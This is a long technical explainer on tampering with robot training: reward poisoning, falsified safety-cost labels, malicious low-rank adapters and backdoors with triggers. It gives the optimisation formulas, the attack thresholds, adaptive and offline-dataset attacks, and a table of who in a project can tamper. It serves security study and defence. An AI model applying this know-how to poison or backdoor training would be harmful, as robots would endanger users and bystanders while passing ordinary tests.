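# Reward poisoning, cost poisoning and malicious adapters in the training of robots and other embodied AI

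## How rewards, costs and adapters teach a robot what is safe

Reward poisoning, cost poisoning and malicious adapters are ways of tampering with a robot's training so that the robot later acts as an attacker chose. None requires the attacker to touch the finished robot. Reward poisoning changes the scores from which the robot learns its task. Cost poisoning changes a separate count of safety violations. A malicious adapter is a small file of extra model weights that alters a larger model once someone installs it.

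A household robot is told to fetch a mug from a kitchen counter crowded with glasses. The program that turns the camera picture and the instruction into movements of the robot's wheels and arm is called an embodied decision model. It may be a neural network that learned by trial and error (a reinforcement-learning policy), a language model that writes a plan for other software to carry out, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and words directly into robot actions. Engineers call the model's rule for choosing actions its policy, written π. Nobody writes a complete rule for "leave the glasses alone" into such a model, so the policy has to learn it from numbers during training, and may fail to.

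### Reward, cost and the budget

For the mug robot the numbers could be simple: a reward when the mug arrives, and a cost of 1 each time the arm touches a glass. A designer could subtract the cost from the reward and train on the result, but would then have to decide in advance how many glasses a mug is worth. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that merging the two signals often produces a policy that is either too risky or too timid. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps two accounts:

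J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]  and  J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t]

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many runs of the policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count a little less. Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, state the goal of training in one line:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

The number κ is the cost budget. Liu and colleagues use the same objective without the discount, adding up the costs of an episode.

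The budget applies to the average cost across runs, so with κ = 2 a robot that touches nothing in nine runs and hits twenty glasses in the tenth is within budget. The sum includes only recorded costs, so a collision that nobody logs does not count toward the budget.

### How the learner's caution follows measured cost

Most of the systems in this field solve the constrained problem with a Lagrangian method, which folds both accounts into one score:

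L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats a short cycle. The program runs the current policy and averages the recorded cost. It then adjusts the policy to raise L at the current price, and afterwards adjusts the price:

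λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured cost − κ))

where α is a step size. Cost above the budget raises λ, and cost below the budget lowers it.

In this invented example, the limit κ is 2 contacts per episode, the step size α is 0.1, and the penalty per contact λ starts at 0. Reaching directly through the glasses earns 5 points more than going around them carefully, but it causes 10 contacts per episode, while the careful route causes none. The first update raises λ to 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. The direct reach then scores 3 points less than the careful route (5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3), so training moves the policy to the careful route.

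If the log misses nine contacts in ten, the measured cost is 1, which is under budget, so λ stays at zero and the robot keeps hitting ten glasses per episode. Even if λ were 0.8, the direct reach would lose only 0.8 points for its single recorded contact and would still score highest. The missing contacts therefore reduce the penalty in two ways, by keeping λ at zero and by lowering the count that λ multiplies. If the log instead shows false contacts on every route, λ keeps climbing and the best-scoring policy may be to leave the mug where it is.

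The same example shows a known weakness of the method, which appears even when no one has tampered with the labels. Once the robot takes the careful route, measured cost is zero and λ falls by 0.2 per update. After two updates it is 0.4, and the direct reach again scores higher than the careful route. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded such swings in cost and λ in a simulated task and damped them with an update that responds faster, which greatly reduced violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem for methods with a single λ. An engineer who sees λ swing during training therefore cannot take that alone as a sign of tampering.

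### Critics, and training from a fixed dataset

An episode's total cost does not show which movement caused the trouble. Most learners therefore also train critics. A reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s, and a cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. The cost critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target of the form

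c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

that is, the cost recorded now plus the critic's own estimate for the next step. This chaining carries information backwards through an episode. If the label at the moment the elbow strikes a glass is a false zero, the estimated cost also falls for the reach that led there, and then for the approach before the reach.

The harm from a low cost estimate depends on the algorithm. In a plain Lagrangian learner, it shrinks a penalty. Jiang and colleagues describe a stricter algorithm, CPQ, which gives the policy credit for reward only on actions whose estimated cost is within κ. CPQ is probably safer when the labels are unpoisoned, but if a dangerous action's cost is wrongly estimated to be within κ, the policy gets full credit for that action's reward.

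Trial and error is dangerous on real hardware. Liu and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where nobody can let a learner test unknown actions on public roads. Offline training avoids this. Engineers first collect a dataset of trajectories, each a sequence of situations, actions, rewards and costs, and the learner trains on it without further contact with the world. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including driving and controlling small walking robots. Its format follows an older collection for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the main addition is an entry for costs.

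Offline training also removes a chance to correct wrong labels. A robot that learns by doing will hit the glass again and, if the logging works, receive a new, correct label, but an offline learner has only the label in the file. Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes a tool that takes a chosen share of high-cost trajectories and rewrites their totals so that they appear to have low cost and high reward. They meant it to imitate accidental recording errors. A cost poisoner would want to make much the same edit, but would pick the trajectories.

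### Where cost labels come from, and SafeVLA

Cost labels are easiest to obtain in a simulator, because the program tracks where every object is and what touched what. In *SafeVLA*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used simulator labels to train a VLA under a cost budget. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned to imitate expert trajectories in simulated houses, and continued its training in 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The model's tasks were to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn.

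They wrote five safety rules as checks on the simulator's state. A violation occurs when the robot

- gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight corner,
- hits something that it saw earlier but that has left its view,
- disturbs fragile items near the object it is handling,
- knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge,
- touches dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

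Each violation adds a cost of 1, whether it is a bump against a door frame in a corner or a falling knife. When a rule covers several steps, the last step receives the whole cost, so the cost critic has to learn what led up to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting all violations equally is a simplification and suggest weighting them by severity as a next step.

The cost budget, κ, was 20% of the converged cost of FLaRe, a baseline that starts from the same model but trains only for task success. In the object-finding task, FLaRe's cost converged at about 11.6, so κ was about 2.3. A budget set this way also depends on measurement. If someone inflated the recorded cost of the baseline run only, the next robot would get a looser limit.

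In simulation, the constrained model's average cost per episode was 1.85 against the FLaRe baseline's 12.36 when finding objects, 0.37 against 7.08 when picking them up, and 8.08 against 43.36 in the combined task. Success rates rose by about three percentage points on average. The published 83.58% reduction in cost comes from adding up the three tasks, so the long combined task dominates it. As the update rule predicts, the multiplier λ rose quickly at first, cost fell below the limit within about a million steps, and success improved gradually after that. An adaptive λ also gave higher success than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

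Safety depended on the training scenes as well as on correct rules. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training recipe in one-room scenes without the special hazards, cost was 5.01 instead of 1.85 and success was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. A supplier of training scenes could therefore make a robot less safe by leaving out hazards, without falsifying any labels.

The evidence from hardware is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policy on a two-armed robot in a pick-up task and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they provide only demonstration videos, not success or cost figures. They also warn that someone could in theory use their method to put unsafe intentions into a model. The warning is apt because the optimiser works equally well whatever the cost labels record.

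Later papers raise other objections to this approach. *VLSA* (2025) points out that a penalty during training discourages unsafe behavior but does not enforce a boundary when the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly objects that the approach leaves some violations and makes robots too cautious. It replaces the single penalty with a safety critic that separates ordinary operation from recovery near unsafe states, and reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA on average across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks.

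*ShieldVLA* also replaces manual cost labels with scores from a vision-language model, which acts as a learned judge by following a written rubric. Outside a simulator, developers have to rely on learned judges, sensors or people for these labels. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can log a contact, but it doesn't register the base pushing over a chair. Human annotators can watch recordings and mark what looked dangerous, or say which of two runs they prefer, and a learned judge can then extend their judgments to millions of steps. Some recent systems use a world model to predict the cost of an action before the robot takes it, as *SafeDojo* (2026) does with generated video. An attacker can intervene at a different point for each source, but the learner receives the same kind of number from all of them.

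### Adapters: a small file with a large effect

Reward and cost shape a model while it trains, whereas an adapter adds the result of training that someone else has done. Fully retraining a large vision-language-action (VLA) model requires data-centre hardware, which *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives as the reason to look for a lighter method in industrial robotics. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the base model's weights and trains only a correction to them.

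One layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. With an adapter the layer computes

W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA

A layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs has 4096 × 4096 weights, or about 16.8 million. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the layer's total. The adapter can be this small because its correction can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input. Robots may need a higher rank. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) cites analyses in which VLAs need ranks near 128, compared with 4 or 8 for language models. At rank 128, the adapter would still be only 6.25% of the layer's size.

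An adapter with very few parameters can change a robot's physical behaviour while barely affecting its success rate. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) froze a VLA with 7 billion weights and trained an extremely small relative of LoRA to make a simulated arm carry objects higher. With 256 trainable numbers, about one for every 27 million weights in the model, the arm carried a bowl 120 mm higher in one training task and 135 mm higher in the other, and still succeeded in 92% of trials. Success on eight tasks outside the training fell from 96% to 24%, a drop that any broader test would reveal. But when Tcheng and Zhu scaled one of their adapters down to 60% strength after training, it still raised the carry height by 32 mm, and success on the other tasks was 93%. Carry height is a harmless preference, and the experiment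 did not involve an attack.

Adapters are also easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made ones on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A user can load an adapter beside the base model or permanently add BA to W₀. If the user shares the merged model, recipients have no separate adapter file to inspect.

### Who could tamper, and with what access

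*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between read access, which lets an attacker observe the rewards in someone's training run, and write access, which lets the attacker alter them. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning assumed one or both, and some needed software on the victim's machine with access to its memory. Such access would be hard for an outsider to get, but several parties in an ordinary robot project already have part of it or can attack without it.

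| Who | What they can change | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Trajectories in the dataset, with their reward and cost entries; which hazards appear at all | The data format, and enough about the task to make false records plausible |
| Annotator | Safety marks and preferences, and through them any judge trained on those marks | The labelling instructions; how the project checks or combines answers |
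| Simulator developer | What the robot observes, and what happens after an action; also costs, if the simulator reports the contacts | The kind of robot and its actions, but not necessarily the task or the rewards |
| Training provider | Potentially everything: data, rewards, costs, λ and the finished weights | Which behaviour to plant; the rest is visible from its own machines |
| Uploader of an adapter | The weights in the adapter file | The base model that the adapter has to fit, but nothing about the victim's data |

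The simulator row is less obvious than the others. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in an action and return the new state of the world, while the user's own code computes the reward. This separation does not prevent an attack through the simulator. Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor by altering only observations and the consequences of actions, without reading or writing any rewards, and it carried over from the simulator to a small wheeled robot. Safety costs may be even more exposed. If the user's code calculates a cost from the simulator's contact reports, as the rules in SafeVLA do, a compromised simulator can falsify the cost even when the cost code is correct.

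The literature on annotators is more general. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats across a robot's life cycle, lists preference data among the training inputs that attackers can poison.

### Degradation, target policies, backdoors and attacks at run time

Attackers with the same access can have different aims. The crudest is to degrade the robot's performance in general. With enough false rewards, the mug robot gets worse at fetching mugs, and its owner will probably notice in the first week. An attacker with a target policy wants one particular behaviour, such as always reaching straight through the glasses. Because this robot still delivers its mug, it will pass a test that counts deliveries and fail only if the test counts contacts.

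A backdoor is harder to detect because the planted behaviour appears only with its trigger. Rathbun and colleagues define it by two requirements. The poisoned policy should earn about as much reward as a clean policy trained the same way when the trigger is absent, and it should take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, whatever the consequences. The attacker also wants the trigger to appear in as few training steps as possible, since a low poisoning rate is harder to spot. Even long testing under normal conditions is unlikely to expose a policy that meets both requirements.

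Run-time attacks alter the inputs to a model that has already been trained. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many of them, including altered traffic signs, false sensor signals and prompts that get a planner to ignore its safety rules. These attacks can work on a model whose training was sound, and if someone removes the altered sign, the vehicle reads the road correctly again. A poisoned robot, by contrast, can misbehave even when its sensors are accurate and its user is honest, and it will keep doing so until someone repairs or replaces the weights. Backdoors can look like run-time attacks because the trigger arrives through the camera or the instruction, but the trigger has its intended effect only on a model that learned the association in training.

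## Reward poisoning: how changed rewards produce a chosen policy

A reinforcement learner settles on the policy that collects the most recorded reward. An attacker who can edit the record therefore faces a well-defined problem: change the rewards until the target policy comes out on top, and change them as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, take over a formulation from earlier attack papers:

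minimise ‖R′ − R‖₂ subject to J′(π†) ≥ J′(π) + ε for every other policy π

R is the true reward function, R′ is the poisoned one, J′ is a policy's score under the poisoned rewards, and π† is the target policy. The double bars denote ordinary geometric distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin ε makes the target policy clearly best, so the learner doesn't settle on another policy that ties with it.

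### The smallest change that reverses a preference

Suppose the mug robot makes a single choice, and one reward covers both delivery and care. Going around the glasses (the safe action) earns 1.0, and reaching through them (the unsafe action) earns 0.6. The attacker wants the unsafe action to earn more than the safe one by ε = 0.1. It currently earns 0.4 less, so the difference between the two rewards has to change by 0.5. Splitting this change equally, by lowering the safe action's reward to 0.75 and raising the unsafe action's to 0.85, gives the smallest distance between the original and changed rewards, about 0.35. Lowering only the safe action's reward, to 0.5, would also work, but the distance would be 0.5.

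If each change can be at most 0.2, the attacker can only tie the two rewards at 0.8. With any smaller limit, the safe action still has the higher reward.

A real robot faces many situations and has far more possible policies. Twenty situations with two actions each give over a million policies. Banihashem and colleagues note that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in one action, which leaves twenty comparisons. The attacker's problem has exactly one solution if every policy keeps visiting every situation. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the whole task, including how the world responds to each action. A learner without a defence then adopts the target policy, which may be arbitrarily bad under the true rewards.

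### When actions have later consequences

Most robot actions affect the rewards the robot can get later. The attacker then has to reverse the order of the actions' Q*(s, a) values, where Q*(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s plus the discounted reward from acting as well as possible afterwards. This lets the attacker change rewards at later steps as well as at the choice itself. Lowering the reward at the end of the careful route is enough, because the critic propagates the reduction back to the point where the robot chooses. Small changes also add up over time. A false reward of size Δ at every step shifts Q* by Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9.

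Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large Δ has to be. Their learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimated value for each pair of situation and action. Their attacker could change each reward by at most Δ as it arrived. They proved that, whatever the attacker does, the estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true values. At worst, then, the best action looks that much worse and the attacker's action that much better. If the true gap between them is more than twice that amount, the order survives. The attack is impossible when Δ is below

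Δ₂ = (1 − γ) × gap / 2

Here the gap is the largest lead, across all situations, that the truly best action has over an action the attacker would accept. A separate threshold, Δ₁, instead uses the smallest lead that the best action has over its runner-up in any situation. Below Δ₁, the learner learns the truly best policy. Between Δ₁ and Δ₂, the attacker still fails, but the learner may not settle on the best policy.

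In the other direction, the attacker can always succeed when Δ is above

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × gap / 2

The proof constructs an attack that raises the value of each target action and lowers the values of competing actions. The γ appears because changing the value of a later situation also changes the values of earlier ones, and the attacker may have to use part of the allowance to cancel that effect.

In the one-step example there is no later reward, so γ = 0 and both formulas give 0.2, the limit found above. With the same gap of 0.4 and γ = 0.9, poisoning is impossible below 0.02 and always possible above 0.38. The theory doesn't determine whether it is possible between those values.

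Zhang and colleagues tried this on a simulated chain of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. The impossibility threshold was 0.0069 and the feasibility threshold was 0.132, but attacks limited to 0.1 also worked. Exceeding the feasibility threshold is therefore sufficient for an attack to succeed but not necessary, so an engineer can count on safety only below the impossibility threshold. That threshold grows with the gap, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards that separate good actions widely from bad ones.

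### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the attacker gives the same event the same false reward throughout training. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also uses the learner's current Q-table to choose each false reward.

The difference matters because a learner can receive a false reward only in situations it visits. Zhang and colleagues' learner acted at random 10% of the time, so with two actions available, it took the one it currently estimated to be worse on 5% of steps. If reaching the attacker's target situation takes three such steps in a row, the chance is 1 in 8,000. With four steps, it is 1 in 160,000. A fixed attack may have to wait for such a sequence, and the wait can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

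In Zhang and colleagues' attack, an adaptive attacker uses false rewards to draw the learner to the most distant target situation, makes the desired action look best there, and then does the same for nearer targets without undoing the earlier results. In grid-like worlds, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of situations. The proof holds only if the attacker has few target situations and can change rewards by as much as the method requires.

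Zhang and colleagues proved an exponential upper bound on the time fixed attacks need, which leaves open whether a faster fixed attack exists. In their experiments on simulated chains of 3 to 12 positions, the time taken by the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length, while the time taken by adaptive attacks grew linearly.

On the five-position chain, a fixed attack left the learner off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps, and an adaptive one for about 30. However, the adaptive attack could change rewards by up to 1.0, and the fixed one by only up to 0.2. When both were limited to 0.1, the adaptive attack had no advantage. The adaptive attack also requires reading the learner's internal state at every step, which probably only the training provider can do in an ordinary robot project.

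Zhang and colleagues' attacker also knows how the environment behaves. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) removed that assumption in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*. Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner, estimates the environment's responses from the data passing through, and can falsify the recorded next situation as well as the reward. It still needs to know which situations can follow each action. They tested the method in a simulated maze.

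### Which tasks an attacker can poison cheaply

The false reward function closest to the true one doesn't always require the least total change to rewards during training. If the attacker in the one-step example sets the rewards to 0.75 for the safe action and 0.85 for the unsafe one, it has to alter every reward for as long as training lasts, including those for the unsafe action it wants the learner to choose. If it instead lowers only the safe action's reward to 0.5, it changes the reward by 0.5 each time the learner chooses that action and makes no changes once the learner stops choosing it.

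In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (ICML 2026), Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues ask when such a self-ending attack exists. They call a task attackable if the sum of all changes to the rewards over T training episodes grows more slowly than T while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

Their result covers linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs). Each pair of situation s and action a has a list of features φ(s, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ(s, a)·θ. The probabilities of the next situation are also linear in these features. Because actions share the weights θ, an attacker can't always change the learner's reward estimate for one action without changing its estimate for another.

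The test looks for a false set of weights θ† under three conditions:

- The target action must beat every other action by at least ε in each situation that the target policy visits.
- The target action's own reward must stay the same.
- The weights must stay within a fixed size.

Let ε* be the largest margin that these conditions allow. An attack that needs little reward poisoning exists if and only if ε* is greater than zero. If there are finitely many situations and actions, standard optimisation software can compute ε*.

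In the one-step example, the features determine whether an attack can succeed with a small total change to the rewards. Suppose a single feature describes both actions, with value 1.0 for the safe one and 0.6 for the unsafe one, and the true weight is 1. Keeping the unsafe reward at 0.6 forces the weight to stay at 1, which leaves the safe reward at 1.0, so ε* = −0.4 and no such attack exists. The unsafe action would win only if the weight were negative, and the attacker would then have to falsify that action's reward too, in every episode. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can lower the safe reward without changing the unsafe one, and ε* is positive.

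Nothing is shared in the special case of a table with a separate entry for each situation and action. For this case, with each change limited to Δ, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover the threshold from 2020, and the available margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). In the one-step example with changes of 0.25, the margin is 2 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 0.1, which is what the attacker wanted.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the features, weights and dynamics, that episodes have a fixed length, and that the learner belongs to a class whose mistakes become rare over time. The impossibility half of the proof uses one standard learner, so another learner on the same task might still be vulnerable to an attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards. A certificate also applies to only one target policy, and a defender usually doesn't know which behaviour an attacker wants. Nor does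 it rule out attacks that make larger changes, and a training provider who controls the whole log may be willing to change a reward in every episode. For attackers who must estimate the environment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a separate method whose total change grows roughly as T^(3/4), under further assumptions about the data and the learner.

Robot control is rarely linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find approximately linear features for three simulated tasks. The attacker wanted the running figure Half-Cheetah to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle. For each task, the researchers tested 100 learned representations that were predicted to be vulnerable and 100 that were predicted to be robust, for up to 20,000 episodes. The attack reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases predicted to be vulnerable and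 in 7% to 12% of those predicted to be robust.

Feature learning is partly random, so the same simulated task came out vulnerable in some trials and robust in others. The certificate therefore applies to a learned representation rather than the physical task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the original environment. A robot developer can treat it, at most, as a reason to compare representations before training.

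### Attacks on deep learners during training

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, because a robot's joint angles and camera images have too many possible values to list. This makes the optimisation problem too hard to solve exactly. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) showed in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can do damage without an exact solution.

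Their attacker sees each situation, action and reward during training and can change the reward, but knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. It picks an arbitrary policy in advance. One version of the attack penalises the learner for acting like that policy, which rules out some actions in every situation, probably including some that matter. The other penalises it for acting differently, which pushes it to imitate arbitrary behaviour. As either attack succeeds, it needs to change the reward less, because the learner takes fewer of the penalised actions, as in the one-step example.

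Xu and colleagues tested six algorithms in eight simulated environments: four simple control problems and four moving bodies. The following scores are for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, under the version that penalises resemblance. Each score is the average over ten runs of the best policy found in training. SAC and TD3 are widely used algorithms.

| Share of training steps changed | Score with SAC | Score with TD3 |
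|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 159 |
| 2% | 55 | 23 |

The timing and target of the changes mattered more than their number. Both algorithms still scored above 3,300 when 1% of rewards were altered at random moments, and above 3,100 when the sign of the reward was flipped at 1% of steps. The attack's effect also varied. The version that penalises difference lowered SAC's score to 2,224 when 1% of rewards were changed, but only to 2,901 when 2% were changed. In a simulated moon-landing task, one algorithm largely withstood both versions.

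An attacker who knows more can do more harm. In a separate test on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, the average reward during training was 30.07 without an attack, 14.75 when the attacker penalised an arbitrary policy, and −2.16 when the attacker penalised an expert's policy.

These attacks were less subtle than their low poisoning rates suggest. In Hopper, the attacker could change a reward by 25, while the average reward per step ranges over only about 4, so a log of the training run would contain a few very conspicuous values. The attacks also aimed only to make the learner perform badly, and Xu and colleagues list the lack of a target policy as a limitation. Xu and Singh addressed this in 2023 with a black-box attack that pushes a deep learner towards a chosen policy, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used as a baseline in 2026.

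### Attacks on stored datasets

Offline training makes the attacker's task harder in one respect, because the stored dataset already contains good behaviour. An online attacker can steer the learner away from good behaviour so that it never collects data on how well that behaviour works. Offline algorithms are also deliberately pessimistic, staying close to actions that the dataset covers because their estimates for other actions are unreliable.

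*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) introduced the policy contrast attack, which works within those limits. The attacker uses the dataset to identify good and bad policies among those the data covers. It then raises the rewards of actions that resemble those of the bad policies and lowers the rewards of actions that resemble those of the good ones. A pessimistic learner still stays within the data, but chooses a bad policy from those it covers.

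The attack was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated data. Policies are scored on a scale where 0 corresponds roughly to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data come from one moderately skilled policy, "medium-expert" data add runs by an expert, and "medium-replay" data are the experience stored while training a medium policy. The total change to the rewards was limited to the amount needed to invert 30% of them, though the share of rewards altered may have been different.

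| Dataset | No attack | 30% inverted at random | Policy contrast attack | All inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

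The new attack lowered the learners' total score over the six datasets by 32%, and random inversion lowered it by 15%. The results varied a lot between datasets. On Hopper's medium-replay data, random inversion did slightly more harm than the new attack. On Half-Cheetah's medium-replay data, a method adapted from the online work brought the score down to 1.7, compared with 37.8 under the new attack.

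Training data can protect a learner from poisoned rewards. In the Walker2d medium row, the learner kept 83% of its score even with every reward inverted. All the data came from a single moderately skilled policy, so a learner that stayed close to the data had little bad behaviour to copy. Mixed datasets gave the attacker more bad behaviour to steer the learner towards. A robotics team that pools demonstrations of uneven quality is therefore probably more exposed than one that trains on a narrow set of competent runs.

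Xu and colleagues also trained four different algorithms on one poisoned dataset. The attack harmed all four, though it harmed AWAC much less than the others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs access to the full dataset.

Later papers have tended to propose new attacks instead of rerunning these two, and independent replications are hard to find. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets the dataset's coverage of action sequences, on which pessimistic learners depend. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for applying the same rigid limit to each data point, and distributes one overall budget instead. Both support the view that offline learners are fragile. However, the numbers from 2022 and 2024 are still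 not a good guide to how much performance current robot models would lose, because those experiments used simulated bodies and comparatively small networks, not vision-language-action models.

### Who can write to the reward channel

Reward-poisoning papers, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, often cite the real-world case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist remarks soon after its release. Tay learned from strangers' reactions, so anyone could supply false feedback. A robot in training, by contrast, usually gets its reward from code on its developer's machine.

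Rathbun and colleagues argue that earlier backdoor attacks assumed an unrealistic level of access, and recent work aimed at robots has moved away from that assumption. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of policies for a physical mobile robot, rules out changes to the reward function and lets its attacker alter only camera images in a small part of the training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) plants a backdoor through a learned world model alone, but does not test the attacks in more realistic robot pipelines. The search for alternatives suggests that writing to the reward channel is not easy.

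Stored data are the more plausible route. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage* assumes a malicious supplier or processor of shared training data, who needs no knowledge of robotics. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes poisoning while the robot is collecting data, which can alter everything that follows in the run, from editing the file afterwards, which changes individual records. An edited reward may contradict the rest of its record. If the reward is a known formula, such as the distance between mug and table, the developer can check it by recomputing it from the recorded positions. If it came from a person's judgement or a learned judge, the developer may be unable to recompute it.

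### Lost reward and lost safety

Most of the attacks in this section have effects that are easy to detect, although the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward attacks as stealthier than attacks on observations or actions, which may be true of the tampering itself. A Hopper that scores 55 instead of 3,500 can barely hop, and anyone who watches a video of a Half-Cheetah running backwards can see that something is wrong. Even if the training log looks normal because the poisoned rewards are high, a single trial with a trustworthy measure of the task reveals the failure.

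That measure may stay the same or even rise when a policy becomes less safe, as in the earlier mug example, where the direct reach earned 5 points more than the careful route.

False rewards alone have limited power to produce that outcome in a robot with a separate cost budget. Suppose an attacker raises the direct reach's advantage from 5 points to 50 but leaves the contact counts accurate. The multiplier λ still rises by 0.8 at each update while the robot hits ten glasses per episode, so the careful route scores higher again after seven updates instead of one. The attack prolongs the dangerous phase of training and can influence how the robot uses the contacts its budget permits, but the constraint keeps pushing the average contact count back towards κ as long as the cost labels are correct. A robot trained on one combined reward has no such constraint.

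## Cost poisoning: how false safety labels make danger look permitted

False cost labels remove the protection that a separate cost budget gives against false rewards. Training still brings the recorded cost to the budget, κ, but the recorded cost no longer matches the robot's actual collisions.

### From a false zero to a dangerous route

If an attacker changes some of the 1s in a dataset's cost column to 0s and leaves everything else alone, the cost critic underestimates the cost of each hazard whose label was changed and of the steps that led to it. The policy's estimated cost drops below κ although its behaviour has not changed, so λ falls. With λ lower, the dangerous route's extra reward outweighs its penalty, and training moves the policy towards it. The rewards are still accurate, so the robot's task score rises if the dangerous route is also quicker.

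In offline training, how cautious the policy becomes depends only on the stored records. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), for example, updates λ by comparing κ with the average cost in a batch of those records.

Their experiments also show that a critic can miss danger when cost labels are missing. They trained a simulated car to drive on a busy highway from recordings with at most one cost label each, at the step where the car first came too close to another vehicle. The cost critic predicted almost no cost anywhere else, even in positions already dangerously close to traffic. Gelo and colleagues then used a second model to spread each label backwards over the steps that made a violation more likely. With those labels, the critic's estimate rose gradually as the car approached other vehicles. The researchers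 report roughly a fivefold reduction in violations across the driving task and a simulated robot arm task. Their original labels were correct but sparse. An attacker who erased a label would leave the same zero in the training data as a supervisor who never marked the step.

The effect is more abrupt in CPQ, which counts an action's reward only if the action's estimated cost is within κ. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that CPQ also estimates costs pessimistically, which should add some margin for actions the dataset covers poorly. The margin probably helps less when the false labels are on well-covered actions, because the critic then has many examples that seem to confirm the low cost.

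### Two routes and one budget

In this invented example, a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowded room, which earns 10 and causes 40 contacts, or a detour, which earns 7 and causes 5. The budget κ allows an average cost of 25 contacts per trip. If the robot takes the short route on a share p of its trips, its average cost is 5 + 35p, so even with accurate labels the budget allows the dangerous route on up to 20/35, or 57%, of trips.

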